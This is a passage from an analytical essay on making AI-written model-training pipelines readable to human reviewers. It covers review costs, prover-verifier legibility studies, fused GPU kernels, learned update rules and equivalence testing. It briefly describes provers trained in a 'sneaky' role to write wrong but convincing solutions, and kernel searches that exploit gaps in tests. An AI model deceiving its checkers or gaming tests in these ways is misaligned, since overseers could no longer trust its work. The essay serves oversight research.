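A third condition, in which the AI follows the rules but nobody reads the code, would separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the readers.

The number of runs matters because one search can get lucky. Suppose the compute that the finished pipelines need varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* percent, at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

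*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (5/*d*)²

runs. For a difference of 4%, that is 25 runs in each condition. With only five, the experiment would reliably detect a difference of about 9% or more.

The company should count arithmetic operations and hours separately. A pipeline that needs more operations to reach the same score has a worse training recipe, while one that needs the same operations but more hours uses the hardware less efficiently. Gundlach draws this distinction in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which studies a public contest to train small language models quickly. Architecture changes appear to account for the largest share of the contest's gains, though this estimate relies on Claude's sorting of the changes into categories. If the same holds for large models, a rule that excluded new architectures would reduce capability more than one that excluded hard-to-read optimizations.

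For the untried recipes, reviewers could also go through the winning unrestricted pipelines, mark whatever breaks the rules, and ask the AI to rewrite those parts legibly. Where the rewritten version scores as well, the requirement adds only the time spent rewriting. The capability lost because of untried recipes may be small, since the more complex methods in the automated safety research described earlier did not consistently outscore simpler ones from the same stage of the search.

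Anthropic already runs a test that could measure how much capability the requirement takes away. It gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Nobody has published a run in which Claude also had to keep the code readable, so we don't know whether the requirement would reduce the speed-up from 52 times to 50 or to 10.

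Another possible task is optimizing the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracked what agents spent on this task in preliminary runs that cost more than $10,000. METR also warns that benchmark problems often don't resemble frontier research. This experiment has the same limitation, because a recipe that only helps at large scale would not show up in either condition.

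### A worked sum

Until someone runs the experiment, a company can estimate the effect from its own assumptions. Suppose a legible recipe needs 4% more compute for the same score, review delays the run by three weeks, and research makes training three times as efficient each year. A rival that starts its run on the same day without a review can use three more weeks of research, which makes its training 3^(3/52), or about 1.065, times as efficient. To match the rival, the company would need 1.04 × 1.065 ≈ 1.108 times as much compute, or about 11% more.

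In general, if the recipe needs a fraction *c* more compute, efficiency grows *g*-fold a year and review takes *w* weeks, then

cost = (1 + *c*) × *g*^(*w*/52) − 1

The sum leaves out growth in hardware, because a delayed run can use any chips that arrive in the meantime. The 4% is invented, and it strongly affects the total. If the recipe needed 20% more compute instead, the total would be 28%.

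The threefold growth rate is a common estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three such estimates, equivalent to roughly 2.8, 3 and 4 times a year. The estimate of 3 comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025) and applies to running models, not training them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times for algorithmic efficiency, citing a 2024 study.

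More recent estimates for training are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about 6 times a year. Among the models with the best algorithms, it was about 9 times, with estimates from 3 to 40. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates 16 to 60 times. That figure comes from the models that had needed the least compute yet to reach a given level, so it partly reflects how little compute latecomers need to match the leaders, and it probably overstates what a leading company learns in three weeks.

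The table gives the total cost for several growth rates and review times, with the recipe's 4% included.

| Efficiency growth per year | 1 week of review | 3 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5% | 8% | 16% |
| 3 times | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| 6 times | 8% | 15% | 37% |
| 9 times | 8% | 18% | 46% |
| 60 times | 13% | 32% | 95% |

With the more recent estimate of 6 times, the original example comes to 15%. A company needs to know the growth rate much more accurately if its reviews take eight weeks than if it keeps them to a week. The estimates are poor, and Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that they differ by an order of magnitude.

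A smooth growth rate is a simplification. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the switch from LSTMs (an older kind of network) to the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) accounted for 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 compute levels. If progress comes in such jumps, most three-week delays hardly reduce capability, but a rare one reduces it a great deal.

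The gains also depend on scale. An earlier estimate was a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. For tiny models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the gain may have been only 20-fold, or 1.35 times a year. A company that used the growth rate for tiny models would estimate the loss from a three-week delay at 1.7%, when the loss at full scale might be 6% or more.

### Whether three weeks is realistic

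Measured reading times provide a rough check on the three weeks. In the Java experiment described in the previous section, participants took an average of 4 minutes and 8 seconds to look for errors in a short method they had never seen. Suppose a pipeline of 100,000 lines has 5,000 functions averaging 20 lines each. At that pace, reading it takes 344 hours, or about 290 lines an hour. The function length is an assumption, but the result is close to the 300 lines an hour assumed earlier for setting code limits.

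Few people can read unfamiliar code carefully for eight hours a day. If each reviewer manages 20 hours a week, the pipeline takes about 17 reviewer-weeks, and six reviewers can finish in three weeks. If two people have to read every module, the company needs 12 reviewers to finish in the same time. Even then, they would miss some problems. The Java participants found only two-thirds of the planted errors in code they hadn't seen before, and reading functions one at a time doesn't show how they work together.

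Later reviews should be much shorter if most of the pipeline stays the same. When a tenth of the code has changed, the reading takes 34 hours, and six reviewers need about two days. At threefold growth, a two-day delay means a loss of less than 1%. Reviewers can also read finished modules while work continues on the others, so only the last changes delay the run.

Review time depends on how much new code the predecessor writes. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this overstates the productivity gain, but a reviewer has to read all the code either way. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep pace with Claude. If the predecessor rewrote the whole pipeline for every run, review would take the full 344 hours each time, so limiting the lines changed per run may save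 more time than reading faster.

### A fixed lag or a slower pace

The 11% in the worked sum is a one-off loss. At threefold growth, it amounts to about five weeks of research, so the company stays five weeks behind an unrestricted rival. The company could make up the difference with hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year, so an 11% shortfall equals a little over three weeks of that growth.

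A slower pace of improvement is more serious because the gap widens each year. Suppose the requirement cuts yearly efficiency growth from 3 times to 2.7. Pipelines without the requirement would be 11% more efficient after one year, 37% after three and 69% after five. Growth could slow like this if a legible pipeline produces a less capable successor, which then does worse research on the next pipeline. Leike warned about performance taxes that compound from one generation to the next.

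A model by Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, helps separate the two cases. It treats AI research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. As AI improves, the human-only share shrinks and each unit of compute does more research. Without more compute or staff, progress speeds itself up only if both kinds of improvement yield more research than they require. Tadepalli's central estimates of these returns are 3.45 for taking over more tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. A return below 1 means that progress slows down. The efficiency estimate has a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and a self-sustaining explosion occurs in 49% of simulations.

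A fixed loss of 11% changes neither return, so in this model it delays an explosion without preventing one. A permanent rule that people must read every pipeline works differently, because some tasks then stay human however good AI becomes. With unlimited AI labor, research capacity cannot exceed

*L* × *s*^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here *L* is the number of human researchers and *s* is the share of tasks that only people do. The constant σ, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. If the readability requirement leaves 5% of tasks to people, capacity cannot exceed about 2,200 times that of the human researchers alone. If it leaves 20%, the limit is 62 times.

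In the model, either limit rules out a self-sustaining explosion, though the first is so high that it would matter only after research had sped up enormously. Many supporters of a legibility requirement would welcome this, but a company comparing itself with an unrestricted rival would see it as a disadvantage.

### A legibility tax on school mathematics

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the best-known measurement of how much capability an AI loses when its work must be easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, they trained a model to write math solutions that a much weaker model could check, then tested whether people could check them too. They called the resulting loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

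Both models came from the GPT-4 family. The stronger one, the prover, wrote solutions to grade-school word problems. The weaker one, the verifier, had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute and scored how convincing each solution was. Training went in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using half of the problems.
2. The prover practices on the other half in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convincing.
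3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data. Both models then restart from their original weights, and the next round begins.

So the verifier has to learn to catch the latest tricks. For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover only to get the right answer. It began writing longer solutions and solving each problem in several ways. Later in training, its solutions became largely unintelligible, though their answers were still right.

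Seventy-five people then had 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. Kirchner and colleagues dropped four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments.

| Prover | Problems solved | How well people judged its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | about 40% | well |
| Trained only for correct answers | 80% | nearly twice as many errors |
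| Trained to be checkable | 60% | as well as before training |

The 60% and 80% figures come from *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). The comparison of people's errors comes from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), which also reports that checkability training kept half of the gain in accuracy. Together, these figures imply a starting accuracy of about 40%.

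The accuracy loss was larger in Kim and Lee's own test, which used an older model with 7 billion parameters. The model reached 57.0% accuracy when trained only for correctness, but 22.3% when also trained for checkability. Accuracy stayed at 56.9% when a separate model rewrote finished solutions, though Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewrites easier to check. They suspect the loss occurred partly because the prover couldn't reason before writing its solution.

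The verifier's size also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier was a tenth of its usual size. When it was as large as the prover, the prover solved many problems but wrote solutions that were hard to read. An AI reviewer as capable as the predecessor might likewise approve code that people can't follow, which is a reason to test legibility on human readers.

### Why mathematics is a weak guide to training code

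School problems have one known answer and fairly standard solutions, and Kirchner and colleagues needed those answers to train both models. A data filter has no such answer, so a reviewer has to decide whether it makes sense for its purpose. Judging in 45 seconds whether a solution is right is also very different from explaining, after hours of reading, what a pipeline does and why.

A more important difference is that the prover did its reasoning in the solution itself. Making it write more clearly therefore restricted how it could think, and Kirchner and colleagues say that their measure of the trade-off may be too pessimistic for this reason. A predecessor can reason in any form and then write clear code. Better names and shorter functions don't change what the code computes. In the first section's example, where the code weights documents of computer code, the terse and documented versions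 would train identical models. The successor can get worse only if the rules change the calculation, for instance by banning a learned filter.

But the experiment used mathematics problems, where speed didn't count, whereas a slow training loop can waste a large share of a company's compute. The capability lost by making a pipeline readable could be well below the 20 points that Kirchner and colleagues observed, or it could be large in a few components and zero everywhere else. Either way, a loss of 20 points on school problems doesn't translate into a percentage of training compute.

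### Readable code may help the predecessor

Some evidence suggests that part of the requirement may not reduce capability, and may even increase it. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was roughly on par with human code by mid-2026, and the company expects it to be better within the year. If they are right, holding the predecessor to the standard of a good human engineer should no longer reduce capability much.

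This evidence is fairly weak. It is the opinion of people at Anthropic, which sells Claude, they don't all agree, and the company reports no blind comparison. Human-written code at an AI company may not be legible in the strict sense either. It would be easy to give engineers unlabeled modules, some written by people and some by Claude, and compare how long they take to explain each one without AI help.

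Readable code might also help the predecessor itself. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of code repositories that behave the same but differ in cleanliness. AI agents created the pairs by making three clean repositories messier and three messy ones cleaner. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 660 trials.

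The agent's success rate was nearly the same on the cleaner code (91.3%) as on the messier code (92.1%). On the cleaner code, it read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and went back 34% less often to files it had already edited. The savings were largest in tasks that spanned several modules, where it read 10.7% fewer tokens, but it read 1.8% more in tasks concentrated in one complicated function.

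Two of the tasks suggest why. In one repository, the cleaning replaced two functions several hundred lines long with short ones that call named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In another, the cleaning added helpers around a complicated piece of logic but left the logic unchanged. The agent had more places to look, and it read 8% more tokens. Rules on function length can produce either result, depending on whether splitting the functions makes the relevant code easier to find.

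Token use on individual tasks ranged from 47% lower to 44% higher, so the average is a poor guide to any one task. Trivedi and Schmitt also work for SonarSource, which makes the tool they used to define "clean", and they chose the repositories and tasks themselves.

Names seem to matter most. Trivedi and Schmitt cite an experiment in which uninformative names cut GPT-4o's accuracy at summarizing code from 87.3% to 58.7%. In another study they cite, nine language models rated the readability of Java code. Renaming identifiers changed the ratings most, followed by removing comments. Fixing the problems flagged by SonarSource's tool barely changed them.

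Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, measured errors instead of tokens. They asked AI models to tidy up 5,000 short Python programs without changing what the programs did, then ran tests to check. They rated each program with CodeHealth, a score for how hard code is for people to follow, sold by the company where Borg and Tornhill work. Five mid-sized models broke programs rated healthy 15% to 30% less often than those rated unhealthy.

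Borg and colleagues tested Claude Code on 1,000 of the programs. It broke 3.8% of the healthy programs and 5.2% of the unhealthy ones. This 27% reduction is within the range for the weaker models, but failures were so rare that the difference was not statistically significant. Readable code may help stronger agents as much as weaker ones in relative terms, but the absolute benefit is small because stronger agents have few failures to prevent.

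Documentation may likewise make up for some of the effort it takes. Barba (2026) argues in *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* that agents can now produce tests, change histories and records of decisions with almost no effort, and that they then use them at the start of every session, but doesn't measure this. The argument also applies only to writing, since Barba holds that people still have to check everything the agent drafts. Most of the added time is therefore likely to go to reading.

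### What readable code costs in tokens and upkeep

Formatting that makes code easier for people to read adds tokens, which a company pays for whenever an AI reads the code. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, removed indentation, line breaks and spaces wherever the programming language allowed it. Across four languages and ten models, this cut input tokens by 24.5% on average and made little difference to how well the models filled in missing code. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, solved 79.1% of problems with formatting and 80.0% without it.

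Removing formatting from Python code saved only 6.5% of tokens, because the language requires indentation and line breaks. Trivedi and Schmitt cite an average of about 4 million tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test. At $3 per million tokens, the price Pan and colleagues quote for one Claude model, a task costs about $12. Even if every token were Python code, formatting would account for 78 cents of that. Pan and colleagues also built a tool that avoids this cost while keeping the code readable. It strips the formatting before a model reads the code and restores it for people, taking 76 milliseconds per sample.

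Comments can add more to an agent's token use than formatting does. In one of Trivedi and Schmitt's repositories, the cleaner version had about 8,200 more lines of comments, and the agent read 1.2% more tokens on it than on the messier one. After the researchers removed redundant comments and evened out the rest, the agent read 18% fewer tokens on the cleaner version. Part of that came from shorter files, but a 13% reduction remained after they adjusted for length. They ran only five trials per task for this comparison, so the exact figures are uncertain. It seems that comments which repeat the code can cancel out the reduction from a clean structure, and that requiring comments only to explain reasons would avoid most of the added tokens.

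Keeping code readable over a long project is harder than writing it well at the start. As described earlier, agents' code gets more tangled as they extend it, even if a prompt asks for clean code. Orlanski and colleagues also found that agents' code grew tangled and repetitive faster than public Python projects have over their histories. No agent solved any of the 36 problems from beginning to end. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, after projects adopted coding agents, warnings from code checkers rose by about 18% and complexity by 39%.

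Agents do clean up code, but not always effectively. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) examined 51,412 changes that agents made to the structure of Java code without altering what it did. Such restructuring was an explicit aim in 26.1% of the agents' commits (saved sets of changes), but it did not consistently reduce the number of known design problems. The agents studied are older than those now writing training pipelines, which may do better. A company should still expect the predecessor to spend some of its time on repeated cleaning, and expect to reject some of the results.

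This upkeep is partly offset, because an unrestricted pipeline gets tangled too, and the predecessor has to read its own tangled code before each change. Over a year of continuous work, the legible pipeline could take less effort to extend, but nobody has run the comparison for that long.

### What researchers have measured so far

Researchers have measured only parts of the time spent writing and reading code. They have timed people on short functions and counted the tokens that formatting, comments and untidy code add, but nobody has timed a review of a complete AI-built pipeline. The evidence on the successor's quality covers single choices, such as a data filter. The evidence on hardware use covers individual components, some of which run several times faster in their specialized form. There are no figures for good recipes that are never tried.

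A company that adopts the requirement can start to fill these gaps by keeping records. It can log how many hours reviewers spend reading and how many days each run waits. It can also save every change that reviewers reject as unreadable, along with the gain the change showed in testing, and later check how much of that gain a readable rewrite recovers. These records would still miss the ideas that the predecessor never proposed. To find those, the company would have to occasionally let a copy of the predecessor work without the rules, on a small model that the company never releases.

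## Components that are fast because they are hard to read

Most of a pipeline can be readable without making the trained model worse, but readability and performance conflict sharply in three places. Low-level code for GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training, runs faster when it combines steps that a reader would want to see separately. Some learning rules are neural networks with no equations to read. An AI can also now add layers to a model during training, after any review of the pipeline has ended.

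### GPU code that merges many operations

A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU. Plain training code calls a separate kernel for each operation, and each kernel reads its input from the GPU's main memory and writes its result back. For simple operations, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a pipeline scales, shifts and then clips one gigabyte of numbers. Three separate kernels move six gigabytes. A fused kernel, which does all three operations in one pass, moves two, so it can run about three times as fast.

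Fused code gets hard to follow when the operations depend on one another. In attention, a language model scores how relevant each token is to every other token, turns the scores into weights and takes a weighted average. Plain code for this is a few lines long, but for a text of 32,768 tokens it has to store a table of over a billion scores. FlashAttention, the usual fused version, computes the table in blocks and never stores it whole, so it has to correct its running totals whenever a new block contains a larger score than any before. This correction isn't in the textbook formula, and a kernel that leaves it out still runs.

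AI systems are good at this kind of optimization. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which people write a scoring program and mark the sections of code that may change. Gemini models propose edits, and the programs that score best become the starting points for further edits. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the block sizes in a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. With it, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule human experts had designed, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

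The second figure is much smaller because the kernel took up a small part of the run. If a kernel takes a share *p* of the run's time and becomes *s* times as fast, the run gets shorter by *p*(1 − 1/*s*). A saving of 1% at *s* = 1.23 implies that the kernel took about 5% of the training time, so an infinitely fast version could have saved at most about 5%. A company deciding whether to accept an unreadable kernel should consider how much time it saves on the whole run.

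This change was also fairly safe, since AlphaEvolve could alter only the block sizes, not the mathematical operation. In another test, it edited FlashAttention's compiler-generated code, which engineers normally look at only for debugging. Its edits made the kernel 32% faster in a model already in use. These edits could have changed the results, so the researchers compared every version with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final one was correct for all possible inputs.

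A fast solution can also be easy to read. AlphaEvolve wrote a seven-line function that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Novikov and colleagues preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Google DeepMind (2025) called these "operational advantages of human-readable code". A seven-line function with two inputs is a favorable case, but it shows that a company should at least ask for a readable solution before accepting an opaque one.

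The search can favor simple code. AlphaEvolve can have a language model grade each program's simplicity, and *Kernel-Smith* (2026), which adapts the same approach to GPU kernels, sorts its saved candidates partly by complexity. From those candidates, a company could pick the simplest kernel within, say, 2% of the fastest. This matters outside Google because any Google Cloud customer can now run AlphaEvolve on its own code, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026).

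Claude achieved a much larger gain, a speed-up of about 52 times, in Anthropic's test on small-model training code. The test scored only speed and correctness, so an unreadable solution could get full marks. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Experts had already worked on Google's kernel, so its 1% gain is probably a better guide to what a frontier company would lose by refusing one AI-written improvement.

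Refusing all fused kernels would sacrifice far more speed. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) mentions a kernel for training Mamba-3, an alternative to the Transformer, that needs 544 columns of a special memory on NVIDIA's newest chips, which have only 512. The kernel fails to compile, and the fallback code was 38.7 times slower, according to a bug report.

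### Learning rules that are neural networks

In reinforcement learning, the update rule decides how a model changes after it receives a reward. People normally write this rule as an equation. A simple one is

loss = −(*R* − *b*) × log π(*a*)

Here *R* is the reward, *b* is the reward the model usually gets, and π(*a*) is the probability the model gave to the action it took. An engineer can check in a minute that reducing this loss makes an action more likely if its reward was above *b* and less likely if it was below.

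Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), whose work appeared in *Nature*, replaced the equation with a neural network called the meta-network. They trained it much as Google DeepMind's learned data filter was trained to score documents:

1. Create a large population of agents, each playing in its own environment.
2. Have each agent output its choice of action and some extra predictions that have no assigned meaning.
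3. Let the meta-network set the loss from the agent's outputs and rewards, and update the agent to reduce it. At first the meta-network is random, so the updates are useless.
4. Measure how well the agents perform, and calculate how a small change in the meta-network would have improved them.
5. Adjust the meta-network and repeat. Then freeze it and use it to train new agents.

The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. On those games, its interquartile mean score (the average of the middle half of results) was 13.86, higher than earlier hand-designed rules scored, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). It also worked on new games and for agents with many more parameters than those used in its training.

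Oh and colleagues could partly interpret what the rule had learned. Some of the extra predictions were about large rewards, and others were about how undecided the agent would be later. But nobody can predict from reading the meta-network which behavior it will reinforce in a new situation. A reviewer who had carefully approved the reward code would still not know what the successor would learn from those rewards.

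All of this evidence comes from games, so it doesn't show that a learned rule would beat hand-written ones at training a language model. For now, a company that bans such rules may lose nothing. If a learned rule does better, the developer could try fitting a short equation to it and measure how much of the gain the equation keeps. Since Oh and colleagues made the process deterministic and published their code, an auditor could also rerun the discovery, though that would confirm only where the rule came from.

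### Layers that an AI adds during training

In doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), a coding agent inside the training run reads the network's internal state and changes its data, objective, update rule or architecture. Its most unusual changes are "code layers", short programs that become part of the network. The agent adds one like this:

1. It imagines a new module after each existing layer and calculates which change to that layer's output would reduce the error fastest. doubleAI calls this measure the phantom gradient.
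2. It writes dozens of short Python functions and checks on a batch of data which one comes closest to the desired change.
3. It inserts the best function behind a gate, a number that multiplies the function's output. The gate starts at zero, so at first nothing changes.
4. Training continues and adjusts the gate along with the weights. If the function helps, the gate opens.

NetEase's *AI亲手改写Transformer架构！DeepSeek自我改造暴涨7分* (2026) describes an experiment on a small language model with 12 layers. The agent added three layers during a run of 1,500 steps, and the gain was equivalent to about 15% of the training. One gate rose to 0.58 within 100 steps. A control with scrambled code did no better than ordinary training, which is good evidence that the gain came from what the functions compute.

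doubleAI also trained a model to carry out classical algorithms, such as sorting. It handled the input sizes it had practiced on but failed at sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Code layers raised accuracy at those sizes from 33% to 79%. In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote code that reads its own internal state and starts a line of reasoning again when it seems to be going wrong. Its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71% with no change to its weights.

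The code layers are short enough to read. The strangest has 20 lines. While the model is still processing the text, it compares the model's earlier predictions with the words that followed, finds the 64 most relevant mistakes and makes a small correction. An engineer could work out what those lines do, probably more easily than what the weights around them do. Predicting how the rest of the network will come to depend on them is much harder.

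A more practical problem is that reviewers would like to see every layer before the run, but a layer may work better if it is added midway. NetEase reports that in an experiment on recalling information from much earlier in a text, a model that gained a layer midway scored 17 points higher than one that had it from the start. A strict ban on changes during training would therefore lose some of the benefit. These are early results from the company that developed the method, mostly on small models, so the loss at frontier scale could be much smaller.

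### A reference version beside the fast one

For kernels, the main remedy is to keep a plain, slow reference version whose results the fast version must match. People read and approve the reference, the company runs the fast version, and an equivalence test compares their outputs on many inputs.

Even a correct fused kernel will give slightly different results from its reference, because it adds numbers in a different order from the plain code. Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, and the order of operations affects the rounding. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. Doing the subtraction first and then adding 1 leaves 1.

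The test therefore needs a tolerance, and the usual one is loose. Most benchmarks of AI-written kernels accept an output *x* if its distance from the reference output *y* is at most 0.01 + 0.01 × |*y*|. Shah and Shrestha derive a tighter limit from the way rounding errors accumulate when a kernel adds *N* numbers:

tolerance ≈ 4 × ε × √*N* × scale

Here ε is the relative gap between neighboring numbers in the format, and the scale is the size of the values involved.

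Suppose a kernel averages 4,076 values of about 1 in single precision, where ε is about 0.00000012. The tolerance is 4 × 0.00000012 × 64 × 1, or about 0.00003. A correct kernel that differs from the reference by 0.000004 passes. Now suppose a buggy kernel pads the list with zeros to 4,096 values, a convenient size for the hardware, and then divides by 4,096. The average is 0.9951, an error of 0.0049. The loose test, which allows an error of 0.02, would accept this kernel. The derived tolerance rejects it because the error is about 160 times too large.

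If the test used a list of exactly 4,096 values, the bug would have no effect and the kernel would pass at any tolerance. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, saw the same pattern with a padding error planted in a softmax kernel, which turns scores into weights. The kernel passed all ten tests at regular sizes but failed six of ten at awkward ones. A company should test the sizes the run will use, as well as sizes just above and below those that suit the hardware.

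The tolerance also depends on the number format. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, ε is 0.0078. For a kernel that kept its running total in this format, the formula would give a tolerance of 2, and a kernel that always returned zero would pass. The rule should require running totals in single precision, which is one of the twelve properties that Shah and Shrestha check.

They applied ten of their twelve checks to 2,638 AI-written kernels that a public system had accepted. Of these, 39.5% failed a check that involves no tolerance. Most of them failed because, given an infinity or a "not a number" value, they returned an ordinary number where the reference did not. Without the check for this, the share falls to 8.7%. Many people who write such kernels would never have considered these inputs, so 39.5% may sound worse than it is. In a training run, though, such values are often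 the first sign that something has broken, and a kernel that hides them removes that warning. The kernels also came from a collection for teaching models to write GPU code, so a frontier predecessor's kernels may well be better.

A badly designed test can reject good kernels. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes three correct kernels that seemed to have errors of 140% because the two versions being compared had started with different random weights. A search that tries thousands of kernels can also find one that exploits a gap in the test. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 designs, recommends tracking measures that the search does not optimize. For kernels, this means hiding some test inputs from the predecessor.

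A proof of correctness would cover every input, including the hidden ones. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) pairs teams of AI agents with formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification. For a training kernel, the proof would also have to bound the rounding error, and a person would still have to read the specification.

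### Small differences over a long run

A kernel that passes the test on single calls can still cause large errors over a whole run. Suppose a weight of 1 should grow by 0.001 at each step, but the kernel stores it in bfloat16. The next number above 1 in this format is 1.0078, so the result rounds back to 1. After one step, the weight is off by only 0.001, which the loose test would accept, but after 1,000 steps it is still 1 when it should be 2.

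Errors in random directions mostly cancel. If each of a million updates is off by a millionth of its size, random errors add up to about a thousandth of one update, while errors that all point the same way add up to one full update. Even random errors change later updates, because those updates depend on the weights. Two correct versions can therefore end up with quite different weights and still train equally good models, just as two random seeds do. The company should compare the losses rather than the final weights.

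A short comparison run does this. The company trains a small model with the fast version and again with the reference, using several seeds for each, and decides beforehand how large a difference it will accept. Suppose the limit is 0.002 bits per byte, and five seeds per version give a standard error of 0.0005 for the difference, as in the earlier example. If the fast version's loss is 0.0006 higher, the true difference probably lies between 0.0004 better and 0.0016 worse, so the fast version passes. With a standard error of 0.0015, the same measured difference would not be statistically significant, but the true difference could be as large as 0.0036, so the fast version should fail until more seeds narrow the range.

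The comparison can miss problems that start late, for example when the company switches to longer texts. To catch them, the pipeline can repeat one step in every thousand with the reference version during the real run. If the reference is ten times slower, this adds about 1% to the compute.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

A reference version works best when people approve it before optimization starts. Sometimes, though, the fast solution comes first, and somebody then has to produce a readable account of it. Kim and Lee's work on school mathematics, mentioned in the previous section, is a small test of the second order. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, froze it, and then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker model could check them.

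The translator is trained in both a helpful and a sneaky role, like the prover in the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues. But in the helpful role it must keep the solver's final answer, even if that answer is wrong. Writing a convincing solution raises its reward when the answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong.

Splitting the work between a solver and a translator recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost by training one model for both goals. On 1,024 test problems, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

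But Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if the final answers match. The solver could reach 12 by a lucky mistake, and the translator could supply a valid argument for 12 that the solver never used. This hardly matters for a school problem, since the reader ends up with a correct proof, but it could matter a lot for a pipeline, because the company runs the original and not the translation.

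Code has the advantage that an equivalence test can compare a fast kernel with its translation on thousands of inputs, whereas a single answer is little evidence of how a solver reasoned. The test misses any mistake that both versions share. For example, a predecessor that misunderstands how to average a padded list could divide by the wrong number in both. A person should therefore check the translation against the intended formula, not just against the fast code.

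### A rule for exceptions

A legibility requirement that allowed no opaque components would be too expensive, and one that allowed any number would mean little. Reward, grading and evaluation code should never qualify for an exception, because people rely on it to know what the successor learns to do and how well it does it. Learned data filters need the separate limits described earlier. For the rest, a company could start with these conditions:

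| Component | What the developer must show | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fused kernel | It matches an approved reference at regular and awkward sizes, treats infinities the same way, and passes a comparison run | Three new ones per run |
| Learned update rule | It beats the best hand-written rule by a set margin on tasks outside its own training, and no short equation keeps most of the gain | One per run |
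| Layer added during training | People have read the code, a scrambled version brings no gain, and the run can return to a copy saved before the change | One at a time, and none alongside a learned update rule |

Each exception should also save at least 1% of the compute for the whole run, or improve the successor by as much as 1% more compute would. AlphaEvolve's block sizes would barely qualify, though they may not need an exception. A kernel that takes 0.5% of the run could not qualify, however fast it became.

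The number of kernels is limited because each one that can be on or off doubles the number of pipeline versions to test. Three kernels give eight versions, which a company can test in short runs. A kernel that has already been used in an approved run needn't count toward the limit, as long as the hardware, libraries and input sizes stay the same. The limits are stricter for learned rules and added layers because neither has an exact reference to check against. If a successor trained with both behaved strangely, it would be very hard to tell which was responsible.

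People must still understand something about every exception. In a comprehension audit, the team should be able to explain the reference version, the tolerance and the inputs the test covers, even if nobody can explain each line of the kernel. For a learned rule, they should know what it was trained on and where it has failed.

The gate limits how much capability the rule for added layers sacrifices. The agent can insert a new layer with its gate locked at zero, and training can continue as before while people read the code. At 300 lines an hour, reviewers can read 20 lines in four minutes. Even if they spent a whole day on them, a three-month run would lose only about 1% of the time in which the layer could have helped.

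## Whether tests and AI reviewers can replace human reading

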